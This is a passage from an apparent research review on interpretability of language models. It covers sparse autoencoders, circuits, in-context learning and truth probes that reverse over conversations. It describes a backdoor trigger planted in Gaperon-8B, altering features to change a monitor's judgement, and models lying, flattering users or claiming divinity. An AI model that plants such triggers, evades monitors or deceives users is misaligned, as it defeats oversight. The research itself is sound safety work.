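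Lubana and colleagues tested it on 50 garden-path sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb and "the old" are the people who crew the boat. They paired each with an unambiguous sentence, such as "The sailors man the boat", and measured how similar the codes for the subject, verb and object were. With ordinary autoencoders, these similarities differed sharply between the ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, but in the predictable part they were almost the same for both kinds. In the examples shown, the predictable part also grouped the words according to the correct reading. Lubana and colleagues conclude that it captures the structure a model needs to parse such sentences.

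It is less useful for detecting when the model reinterprets a sentence. The model computes its activation at "man" before it has read "the boat", so that activation cannot contain a correction. A signal that looks the same whether or not a sentence was misleading also cannot show whether or when the model changed its reading.

The results on stories are more promising. In 50 synthetic stories with clear boundaries between events, the predictable part was much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Ordinary autoencoders showed little similarity in either case and tended to group tokens by word, putting one "and" with another. A lasting frame might also appear as a run of tokens with similar predictable parts, which stops where the frame ends. But a new scene also ends such a run, so the method would need controls to distinguish a change of frame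 from a change of scene. Lubana and colleagues did not test the garden-path or story signals by intervention. Their one intervention, on a different task, changed the model's predictions as intended for four of nine targets.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach. It sets aside 20% of the features as "high-level" and trains them to have similar values on adjacent tokens and different values in different texts, leaving the rest free to vary. In a test that joined a passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and part of the Bhagavad Gita, the high-level features changed at the joins, while those of an ordinary autoencoder flickered from token to token. The high-level features clearly detected the changes of topic, but their smoothness comes partly from how the autoencoder was trained, so it is weak evidence that the model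 itself holds a steady state.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide how long each feature should last. Each feature *j* has an ordinary activation a_j at every token and a running state h_j:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t).

The coefficient λ_j lies between 0 and 0.999, and the higher it is, the more the state carries over from earlier tokens instead of following the current one. Most features were fast, and a few were slow. The slowest features, selected without labels, predicted a text's subject nearly as well as features picked using subject labels. Slow features also kept evidence of a prompt injection available over long contexts, and altering them changed a monitor's judgement, which neither of the other two methods had shown. The persistent version adds one number per feature, about 16,000 in all, while Temporal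 Feature Analysis adds roughly a billion parameters for a dictionary of the same size.

Persistence makes a change harder to date. Suppose λ is 0.99 and a feature switches fully on when the model adopts a new frame. The feature's slow state takes 69 tokens to reach half its final value, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5, and an old feature's state takes just as long to fade by half. A monitor that read only slow states would detect the change a few sentences late. Researchers could use the slow state to detect a change and the feature's ordinary activation to date it.

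### A switch traced to its cause

Researchers have followed one abrupt switch almost all the way through a model. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an English and French language model, planted a trigger during pre-training. When three particular Latin words follow an English prompt, the model continues in French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the switch by activation patching. They measured the difference D between the model's average scores for a set of French words and a set of English ones, and calculated how much of the switch a patch restored after they had corrupted the trigger:

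recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_triggered − D_corrupted).

If D is 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with the corrupted version, a patch that raises D to 3.1 recovers 62.5% of the effect.

In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position, but no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, where no component adds to it. The feed-forward network in the last layer turns it into higher scores for French words, which accounts for about 63% of the effect. The order of the trigger's tokens also matters, since the model favoured French on 98% of prompts with the trigger intact but on only 12% when Kulumba and colleagues scrambled its tokens.

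They also trained linear probes to tell French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but in many of the middle and later layers they classified the triggered text as English. Yet corrupting the last position in any of those layers stopped the model from switching to French, so the probes had missed a switch that those layers were helping to produce. Similarly, a probe trained on Copernican textbooks might miss a Copernican reading that the model had reached by an unusual route.

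Kulumba and colleagues propose that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to ordinary French, but they acknowledge that ordinary French has no stable direction in those layers. Corrupting the last position is also an imprecise test, because the model predicts its next word from there and the damage can produce nonsense. The findings cover one trigger in one model. A second trigger, for German, gave inconsistent results, probably because the model had seen little German.

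A change of language is much easier to trace than a change of frame. French and English use different words, so the researchers could measure the switch at the very next token. Ptolemy and Copernicus would both write about the Sun, the Earth and the planets, so word lists couldn't reliably tell them apart. The researchers also knew the trigger's position and effect, because people had planted it. Lastly, a model can switch to French without changing its frame, and may still count the Sun as a planet, as Ptolemy did.

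### Different circuits, same computation

If the circuits extracted from a model before and after a suspected change of frame differ, that does not necessarily mean the model now works in a different way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference with a task in which the mechanism should stay the same. The model sees a random sequence such as "A B C D", then some other tokens, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". Induction heads, described in an earlier section, do this kind of copying. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the pre-training data.

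An automated method extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. It tested each connection by removing it, and kept only those whose removal noticeably changed the output. At first, the results suggested that the models used separate mechanisms for common and rare tokens. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 27% of the connections appeared under all five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixture). Circuits from rarer tokens reached 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, compared with only 71.7% when circuits from more common tokens were tested on rarer ones.

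The apparent specialisation disappeared when Makou and colleagues tested what the differing connections did. They added the connections found in only one frequency band to the core that all conditions shared. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, which is 97% as much. The gain on other bands was at least 81% as large in every model. Connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model.

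Much of the variation came from the extraction itself. When the researchers extracted the circuit again using new examples from the same band, pairs of circuits from the largest model had an average overlap of 0.385, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The repeated circuits still performed equally well on one another's data.

This negative result would mean little if the tests could not detect a real difference, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. The tests found the difference in the six networks that clearly used different components for the two rules. In the frequency experiment, the tests could still have missed an advantage of one or two percentage points, or specialisation among features inside a component. Even so, the design would suit a study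 of frames, in which researchers could extract several circuits from each side of a suspected change and test each on texts from the other side.

One behaviour in a single network can have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as logical operations, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. This search found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

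Larger networks had more explanations, while networks that learned several functions at once had fewer, at least up to four functions. A language model learns a vast number of tasks, so its circuits may be less ambiguous than those of these networks. Méloux and colleagues point out that nobody has shown this, and the variety in Pythia's circuits gives some reason to doubt it.

### Yellow shovels

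Lists of active features are unstable too. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the features active on the word "shovel" in "This is a shovel" with those active on the same word in "This is a yellow shovel". Adding compatible adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the original features, and the share rose with each adjective. The original features should have remained, alongside some new ones, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

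The model may not have lost the information. In the middle layers of the main model tested, about 60% of the missing features had been active at an earlier layer. At the noun, most of these were close to zero rather than strongly negative, so a small shift could have switched them off.

This is a problem for the test of breadth. If 40% of the features on "planet" changed between two passages, a researcher might take it as a sign that the model had reorganised its concepts of astronomy, but an adjective alone can change that many. Counts of changed features need a baseline from harmless edits, preferably measured on the same words.

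### Is it enough to predict and control?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their own result, that an explanation does not have to be the only valid one if it lets people predict and control what a network does. Much of this applies to a monitor for changes of frame. A signal is useful, whichever of several circuits it belongs to, if it rises at the right sentence, does not respond to verse or role-play, and changes the model's answers across astronomy when researchers alter it.

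It is hard to know how far the prediction and control extend. The probes for French worked on ordinary French but failed on the triggered text. Hanna and Mueller's grammatical features controlled the next word but hardly affected later answers. Explanations can give the same predictions for every text a researcher has tried and different predictions for the next one, and a monitor for new frames will mostly be used on texts that nobody has tried.

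The reply is weakest on content. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, the two theories that Fu and colleagues looked for in their networks. Both theories fit a simple spring equally well. If explanations were judged only by how well they predicted a network's answers about springs, an explanation could have been based on either theory and still have passed after the network switched to the other.

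## Do representations reorganise suddenly as context accumulates?

One word can settle the meaning of a garden-path sentence, but other reinterpretations need more evidence. A reader may need dozens of messages to work out what the code words "apple" and "milk" stand for. A language model can process thousands of such messages in a single context while its weights stay fixed, so researchers can track how its activations change as examples accumulate.

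### Familiar words in a new layout

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave Llama 3.1 8B the list of words visited. The model never saw the grid, but after enough of the walk it continued the list with neighbours of the current word.

The researchers averaged the model's recent activations for each word and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The words came to form a slightly distorted grid along the first two directions as the context grew. In a second experiment, the layout was a ring. The model's vectors for "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, as they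 were in the new layout.

To measure the match, Park and colleagues used the *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², over all neighbouring pairs *i* and *j*,

where h_i is the average vector for word *i*. Take three words on a path A–B–C, and suppose each vector is a single number. If A, B and C are at 0, 2 and 1, the energy is (0 − 2)² + (2 − 1)² = 5. If they are at 0, 1 and 2, it is 1 + 1 = 2, because neighbours are now closer together. (This counts each pair once. Park and colleagues' formula counts it in both directions, which doubles every value.) The energy would also be zero if all the words sat at the same point, so they repeated the analysis with the vectors rescaled to a fixed spread and got similar but noisier results.

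They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid next words. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly. They interpret this as the model learning the layout first and then using it to predict.

They call the reorganisation sudden. The clearest evidence is the accuracy, which rose slowly and then faster when plotted against the logarithm of context length. Two straight lines fitted the curve well, so the transition on the grid was a bend rather than a jump. It came later on larger grids, and a power law could describe how its timing changed with grid size.

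Another internal measure changed more steadily. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 27B word sequences from walks on a six-by-six grid and measured how sharply its activations changed direction from one token to the next. The path through activation space became straighter with each increase in context from 64 to 1,024 tokens, while the gap between the model's scores for valid and invalid next words widened. But they compared only five context lengths, too few to rule out a sharp change between two of them.

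### Is the map a by-product of copying?

A model can do well on this task without a map. Two consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so if "bird" followed "apple" earlier, "bird" is a valid prediction the next time "apple" appears. Induction heads do this kind of copying. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, tested this explanation by switching off attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.60 without the four strongest induction heads and to 0.40 without the top 32. It fell to about 0.30 without the top 32 previous-token heads, which supply the first half of the induction circuit. Switching off 32 other heads at random left accuracy at about 0.85.

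Arditi argues that the previous-token heads also create the map. They add information about the preceding word to the current word's vector, and in a walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's vector therefore contains itself plus roughly the average of its neighbours. In the path A–B–C, with starting positions 0, 2 and 1, this mixing gives

A = 0 + 2 = 2, B = 2 + (0 + 1)/2 = 2.5, C = 1 + 2 = 3.

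B is now between A and C, and the energy has dropped from 5 to 0.5. Part of the drop comes from the points moving closer together, but stretching them back to their original spread would give an energy of 2, the same as for the correct order. Arditi applied this mixing to 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and a single round produced a clear four-by-four grid.

Switching off the top 32 induction heads cut accuracy by more than half but left the grid visible, so a clear grid does not guarantee good predictions. Switching off the previous-token heads disrupted the grid.

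Park and colleagues rejected copying as an explanation because the accuracy curve did not match the one they calculated for a model that recalls every word's neighbours after seeing the word once or twice. That calculation assumes perfect recall, but real induction heads may need more repetitions, so the mismatch does not rule out copying.

Arditi acknowledges that the copying explanation doesn't show why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, since previous-token heads work from the start of the text. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a possible reason in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They proved, for a simplified transformer, that each word's vectors settle towards a fixed vector as the text grows, and that these fixed vectors come to reflect the layout from layer to layer. Their upper limit on a vector's distance from its final value shrinks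 with the square root of its position in the text, so it halves when the text becomes four times as long. This would produce a gradual change. The proof assumes attention patterns that work like a generalised form of induction head, which they report account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

Even if copying creates the map, the model might still use it. Park and colleagues shifted a word's activation along the first two principal components to the position of another word on the ring. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the shift. Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* reports that removing the three directions that carried most of the grid lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions had no such effect. Switching off 32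 copying heads alone lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing the grid directions as well lowered it to 20%. Guessing would give 18.8%.

These interventions show that the directions affect the model's output, but not that the model uses them as a map. The directions also help distinguish one word from another, so shifting "apple" to the position of "sand" might just make the model treat the current word as "sand" and copy whatever followed "sand" earlier.

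A better test would use neighbours that never appeared side by side in the context. Hosseini and colleagues found that the model predicted new five-word walks almost as well as ones it had already seen, which they take as evidence against copying alone. However, the word pairs within those walks did not have to be new. A six-by-six grid has 120 possible steps between words, so a 1,024-word walk takes each step about eight times on average, and an induction head needs only these repeated pairs to predict the next word.

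Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, came closer to this test with a grid and a ring. They patched the activation at the last word of a grid walk into a ring walk that ended on the same word. This transferred 60% of the preference for grid neighbours at layer 16, 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30. In the late layers, the patch also made the model favour grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring walk. But those pairs could have appeared in the grid walk that supplied the activation, where induction heads could have copied them. The layer 30 result is unsurprising, because the model has only 32 layers and a patch that late replaces almost everything that determines the next word.

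Their steering result is more informative. They added the average difference between grid and ring activations to new ring contexts, which produced 45% of the full shift towards the grid, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length. They conclude that copying and a representation of the overall layout work in parallel. This is plausible, but the grid experiments give stronger evidence for copying. A task that copying can solve is also a poor test of whether a model has reinterpreted its words.

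### Can the model use its map for anything else?

If a new layout had become part of a model's interpretive frame, the model should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. In all four, the words' vectors came to match the layout.

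The models predicted valid next words when they only had to continue a walk in their own reply. They did poorly when the walk was in the user's message and the prediction had to come a few formatting tokens later, even though the vectors matched the layout equally well in both cases.

In a harder task, the researchers followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. The models then had to apply the rule to another word. They succeeded about 40% of the time on the four-by-four grid and mostly did worse on the larger one. Some models scored above 75% on the smaller grid when the prompt gave every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The vectors for the same words also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert".

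They also tested four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Several did well when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given an explicit description of the layout.

The reorganisation therefore scores poorly on breadth. Although sixteen representations changed together, this had little effect on what the models could do with the words.

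### Two orders of the week

Unlike the words on the grid, days of the week already have an order, which language models normally represent as a circle. Park and colleagues shuffled the days into a new ring and gave the model pairs of days that were neighbours in it. The usual circle remained in the first two principal components. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, the components along which the Dirichlet energy fell.

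Even so, the model began by predicting according to the ordinary week, quickly became less likely to do so, and switched to the new order after enough examples. A researcher who plotted only the first two components would have concluded that nothing had changed, because the leading components describe the largest differences between the activations, which need not be the ones that determine the answer.

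The outcome can differ when the prompt states the new order as a rule. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that "the only valid order" of the days was a shuffled one. They correlated the distances between the models' vectors for the days with the distances expected under each order. In the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the correlation averaged 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the ordinary one. The new order also dominated when the rest of the prompt mentioned a day without asking about order.

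Where researchers read the activations partly explains the difference. David and Fomin found the ordinary week at the token for the day and the new order at the end of the sentence, whereas Park and colleagues had averaged activations at the words themselves. Model size probably matters too, since a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the ordinary week, and an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model that Park and colleagues used did not build the new order at all.

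David and Fomin also tested whether these activations affect the model's answers by replacing one day's activation with another's. The larger models then named the day that followed the substituted day in the new order. In another experiment, the prompt stated that the days formed a tree, with some days as parents of others. The vectors then grouped the days by their level in the tree, and the circle disappeared. This comes closer to a change of frame than the grid does, because the context replaced the model's established way of relating the days with a different kind of structure. But the prompt announced the change outright, so the model may only have been following an instruction.

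### How steady evidence can look like a sudden switch

A model's answers can switch abruptly even if the evidence behind them builds up evenly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, for example that it should answer as a psychopath would or that it should not. If *p* is the probability of the first, its *log-odds* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when *p* is 50%. Their equation is

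log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am,

where *b* is the starting value before any examples, *N* is the number of examples in the context, and *m* is the strength of steering. The constants γ and α set how quickly evidence accumulates, and *a* sets how much effect steering has. Context and steering simply add up.

Suppose the log-odds start at −6 and, with α set to zero for simplicity, each example adds 0.5. The table shows the resulting belief with and without steering that adds 2 to the log-odds.

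| Examples | Log-odds | Belief | Belief with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 8 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 12 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 16 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 20 | 4 | 98% | 99.8% |

The first eight examples together add 4 to the log-odds, and so do the next eight, but the first eight raise the belief by about 12 percentage points and the next eight raise it by 76. Someone who looked only at the more probable answer would see no change until the twelfth example and then a complete reversal, even though that example adds no more to the log-odds than the others.

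A steering push of 2 moves the midpoint from 12 examples to 8. Its effect on behaviour depends heavily on how many examples are in the context. With no examples, the push raises the belief by less than two percentage points, but with ten it raises the belief from 27% to 73%. In real models, α is above zero and each new example counts for less than the one before. If evidence grew with the square root of *N*, the same push would move the midpoint from 12 to about 5.

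Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They filled its context with up to 128 yes-or-no questions, answered in the manner of one of five personas, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They also steered the model with the average difference between its activations for answers that matched the persona and answers that did not. They fitted the equation's constants at some steering strengths and used them to predict the model's behaviour at others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the observed behaviour. They also predicted the switching point, which is the number of examples at which the persona becomes the more likely source of an answer. Predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.97. These are strong results, but the correlations do not show by how many examples a typical prediction missed.

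It is less certain that the change inside the model is smooth. The researchers fitted the equation to averages over many contexts. If the model switched abruptly in each context, but after a different number of examples each time, the average would still be smooth. Tracking individual contexts could show whether the change is gradual or abrupt. The equation also covers only two hypotheses, both chosen in advance. Steering worked in only one or a few layers and within a limited range of strengths.

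The equation has the same form as the one Wurgaft and colleagues used for networks choosing between two solutions during training, except that examples replace training steps. Kowalyshyn and colleagues applied a version of it to graph tracing. They assumed that a layout with more connections starts with lower log-odds, and found that the grid, with 24 connections, needed more evidence than the ring, with 16. They argue that copying would not produce this difference. But a random walk returns to recent words more often on a ring than on a grid, which could also make copying easier on the ring.

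### Detecting that the rule has changed

In most experiments so far, the evidence in the context supported the same rule or layout throughout. A change of frame during a conversation may instead begin when new evidence contradicts earlier evidence. The model then has to identify which part of its context is out of date.

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, studied a simple version. A transformer reads pairs of inputs and outputs that follow one linear rule up to an unknown point and another linear rule after it, and has to predict each output before seeing it. The best strategy is to consider every possible change point *k*, work out a prediction m_k from the data after it, and average the predictions:

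ŷ = Σ_k α_k m_k,

where α_k is the probability of that change point given the data. If one possible change point has a probability of 0.75 and leads to a prediction of 4, and another has 0.25 and leads to 10, the average is 5.5. As evidence for the second grows, the prediction moves towards 10.

Dudley and colleagues proved that a transformer can approximate this average as closely as desired. Their construction keeps running totals of the data. For each possible change point, it subtracts the total up to that point from the current total, which leaves the total for the data since then. Later layers calculate the probabilities and the average. The number of attention heads grows with the number of possible change points, but one head is enough if the model is given the change point. Because the theorem concerns only predictions, it does not guarantee that the transformer identifies the correct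 change point. It also does not guarantee that training would produce such a network.

Separate evidence comes from small transformers that the researchers trained on sequences of 30 pairs, in which the rule changed somewhere between the 10th and 20th pair. They then tested the models on 5,000 sequences in which the rule changed after the 12th pair. Every model's error jumped at the change. Models that had to detect the change kept using the old rule at first and needed several more pairs to recover. For models given the change point in advance, the error rose only to about its initial level, because they dropped the old rule at once but had no data on the new one. Both kinds came close to the best possible predictions for the information they had, and a similar experiment with simulated dynamical systems gave the same pattern.

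In one variation, the new rule was nearly the reverse of the old one. A model with access to the change point used the earlier data to predict the new rule. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes the two rules are unrelated.

All of these networks were trained on sequences that contained exactly one change, in a known range of positions. The astronomy text that a language model processes may not follow that pattern, and the alternatives are not limited to linear rules. Dudley and colleagues also compared only the networks' predictions with the ideal ones, so it is unknown whether the trained networks use running totals or some other method. The construction suggests looking for a probability for each possible change point. If a network calculates these probabilities, a linear probe might be able to read them from its activations and show where in the text the network places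 the change.

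## Why can a truth direction reverse during a conversation?

A linear probe can show when a change happened during a conversation only if its scores mean the same thing as the context grows. One of the best-studied probes finds a *truth direction*, a direction in activation space that separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. Researchers usually train such probes on short statements with no preceding text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Lampinen, Li and colleagues, tracked a truth direction in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, through several conversations. By the end of some of them, the probe scored false answers about the topic of the conversation as truer than the true ones.

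### Measuring a reversal

The researchers prepared yes-or-no questions with known answers. Some were general, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others concerned the subject of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). They added each question to the end of the context twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. The probe could therefore score both answers, including the one the model would not have given. The *margin score* compares them:

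margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)], over all questions *q*,

where φ is the probe's score, which is higher for answers it classes as true.

Suppose there are two questions. Before a conversation, the true answers score 3 and 2 and the false ones −2 and −1, so the margin is 5 + 3 = 8. Afterwards, the true answers score −2 and 1 and the false ones 2 and 0, so the margin is −4 + 1 = −3. The true answer to the second question still scores higher than the false one, so a negative margin does not mean that every answer has reversed. If the conversation had lowered all four scores equally, the margin would have stayed at 8.

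### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on general questions with no earlier conversation. They then tested it after a short exchange in which the user declared that today is "opposite day" and the model gave wrong answers to two example questions. The margin shrank after the declaration and became negative over the next two turns. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers also reversed. Both results recurred in another model, Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

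The probe may have learned which answer the model is supposed to give rather than which answer is true, since three turns are unlikely to have changed what the model represents as true about basic science. The expected answer is normally the true one, so the training examples could not separate the two. The researchers therefore trained a more robust probe by adding general questions in the opposite-day context, still labelled by their real answers. A probe that tracked only the expected answer would get these wrong. They used the more robust probe to study longer conversations.

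### What reversed and what held

In one conversation, taken from earlier research, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (supposed centres of energy in the body) and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers presented Gemma with replies written by other models as if they were its own. In both conversations, the margin became negative for questions about the conversation's subject and stayed roughly the same for general questions. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern.

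| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| general facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| the model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The "true" answers about consciousness are the ones the researchers counted as factual, such as denying that the model has qualia. They included the chakras conversation because its answers are less open to dispute. In the second row, Gemma also became worse at questions such as whether it is a language model, which shows that the effect can extend beyond the subject of the conversation.

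The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same messages about consciousness, so it did not depend on replaying another model's words. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. In the chakras conversation, the margin moved much of the way back after one more exchange, in which the user announced an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies, but it did not rise above zero.

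Explicit fiction had far less effect. The margin hardly moved when the model had supposedly written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun. A story about a language model that becomes conscious moved it somewhat more, but much less than the conversation on the same theme did.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The difference could be due to size itself, or the smallest model may make less use of its context. The researchers could not run the longer conversations on Qwen3 14B because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly to begin with.

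Steering was unreliable too. For this test, the researchers found a direction at the token *before* the answer that predicted whether the answer would be "Yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "No" more likely. But it had similar effects before and after the consciousness conversation, so steering that works in one long context may fail in another.

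### A changed belief, a changed role or a faulty probe?

A lasting change of belief is the least plausible explanation. A model that had come to believe it was conscious should not represent the opposite as true one message later, when it takes the other side. The partial recovery after self-criticism is also too quick for a lasting change. What Chalmers calls active judgments could still have changed, since they could differ from one turn to the next, but then "belief" means little more than the model's current state.

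Lampinen and colleagues favour the second explanation, that the representations follow the role the model is playing. This fits both the argument between the two copies and the replayed scripts, which put Gemma in a role it had not chosen. The stories make it unlikely that the subject matter alone causes the reversal, but they do not completely isolate the effect of role. In the conversations, the model had also made the disputed claims in its own voice, so the probe could be tracking consistency with its earlier replies. Not every role has this effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that prompting a model to play a historical figure barely moved its truth representation, a result discussed in the next section.

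The third possibility is that the probe never measured truth. The opposite-day training rules out one version of this, but a probe can fail in other ways. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement. Gemma's reversal can't have the same cause, because it persisted through the later layers and the questions did not change. But the result shows that grammar alone can reverse a probe that is nearly perfect on statements like those it was trained on.

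A model may also still distinguish true statements from false ones when a probe fails. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts, definitions and logic, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). These probes worked on one another's statements, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 when the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of example together detected these cases too, so the activations did contain the information. Gemma might likewise have kept the true answers about chakras along another direction, which the probe used in that conversation could have missed because it was trained only on general questions.

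A small part of the evidence suggests that a probe might track the answer a model keeps rather than the truth. Tran (2026) draws this conclusion in *Not One Belief*, after training a probe on models' first answers to trivia questions and keeping it fixed while the user asked again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when a wrong answer became right, as a truth probe's should, but it also rose for 79 of 80 questions on which the model repeated a wrong answer. However, the score fell when right answers became wrong, as a measure of truth would, and the main pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models.

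Lampinen and colleagues did not establish what causes the reversal. They read the truth direction after the answer was already in the context, so they could not test whether the direction had influenced that answer. Asking the question might also have changed the role the model was playing.

### Rotation from layer to layer

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism in how a model processes a single prompt. They gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each layer and each instruction, they calculated a truth direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They compared the honest and lying directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

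The two directions began nearly parallel. From about layer 9 the lying direction turned away, passed through a right angle, and ended up nearly opposite the honest one. The researchers propose that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms its representation to follow the instruction. They measure the turn with

r = largest value of (cᵢ − cⱼ),

where cᵢ is the similarity at a layer in the first half of the model and cⱼ is the similarity at one in the second half. If the similarity falls from 0.9 to −0.6, r is 1.5.

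The researchers ran the same analysis on other tasks. In the sycophancy task, the model had to agree with a user's wrong opinion. In the perspective task, Alice and Bob face each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left, and the model had to say on which side Bob sees it. This task had nothing to do with truth, so the researchers compared the directions that separate left from right. They used hallucination as the control, because a model that gets a fact wrong through ignorance has no correct answer to transform. To test significance, they shuffled the true and false (or left and right) labels 10,000 times and recalculated r each time.

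| Task | Average r | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| lying | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| sycophancy | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| another person's perspective | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| hallucination (control) | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The results are strong for lying and perspective but not for sycophancy, where shuffled labels gave a rotation at least as large 63% of the time. Hallucination was a control that should have shown no rotation, but its rotation, though the smallest, was statistically significant. Yang and colleagues describe the geometry of hallucination as curved, with no single direction to compare, and in that case r means little.

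They also used activation patching to look for a cause. When they replaced the activations of a few attention heads in honest runs with the average activations from lying runs, the model's answers shifted towards lies and the truth direction rotated. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either. The researchers conclude that lying and rotation share a cause, but they don't claim that the rotation produces the lies. The direction also rotated when the prompt never mentioned lying and only gave the model a role with a motive to lie, such as a car salesman who wants to close a sale.

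This could explain the opposite-day result, where an instruction also tells the model to invert its answers. It fits the longer conversations less well. If Gemma retrieved the facts first and inverted them later, the probe should still have scored the true answers higher in some layers. But Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal in every layer where they could read truth reliably, starting at about layer 25. An earlier, unreversed stage might exist in layers their probe could not read. Yang and colleagues tested only short prompts on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

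### Distance from the assistant

If the reversal comes from a change of role, an independent measure of role would help. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built one for three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and asked every character the same 240 questions. They also asked the questions of the model in its ordinary persona, the helpful assistant. The *assistant axis* is the difference between the average activations:

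v = (average as the assistant) − (average across the characters).

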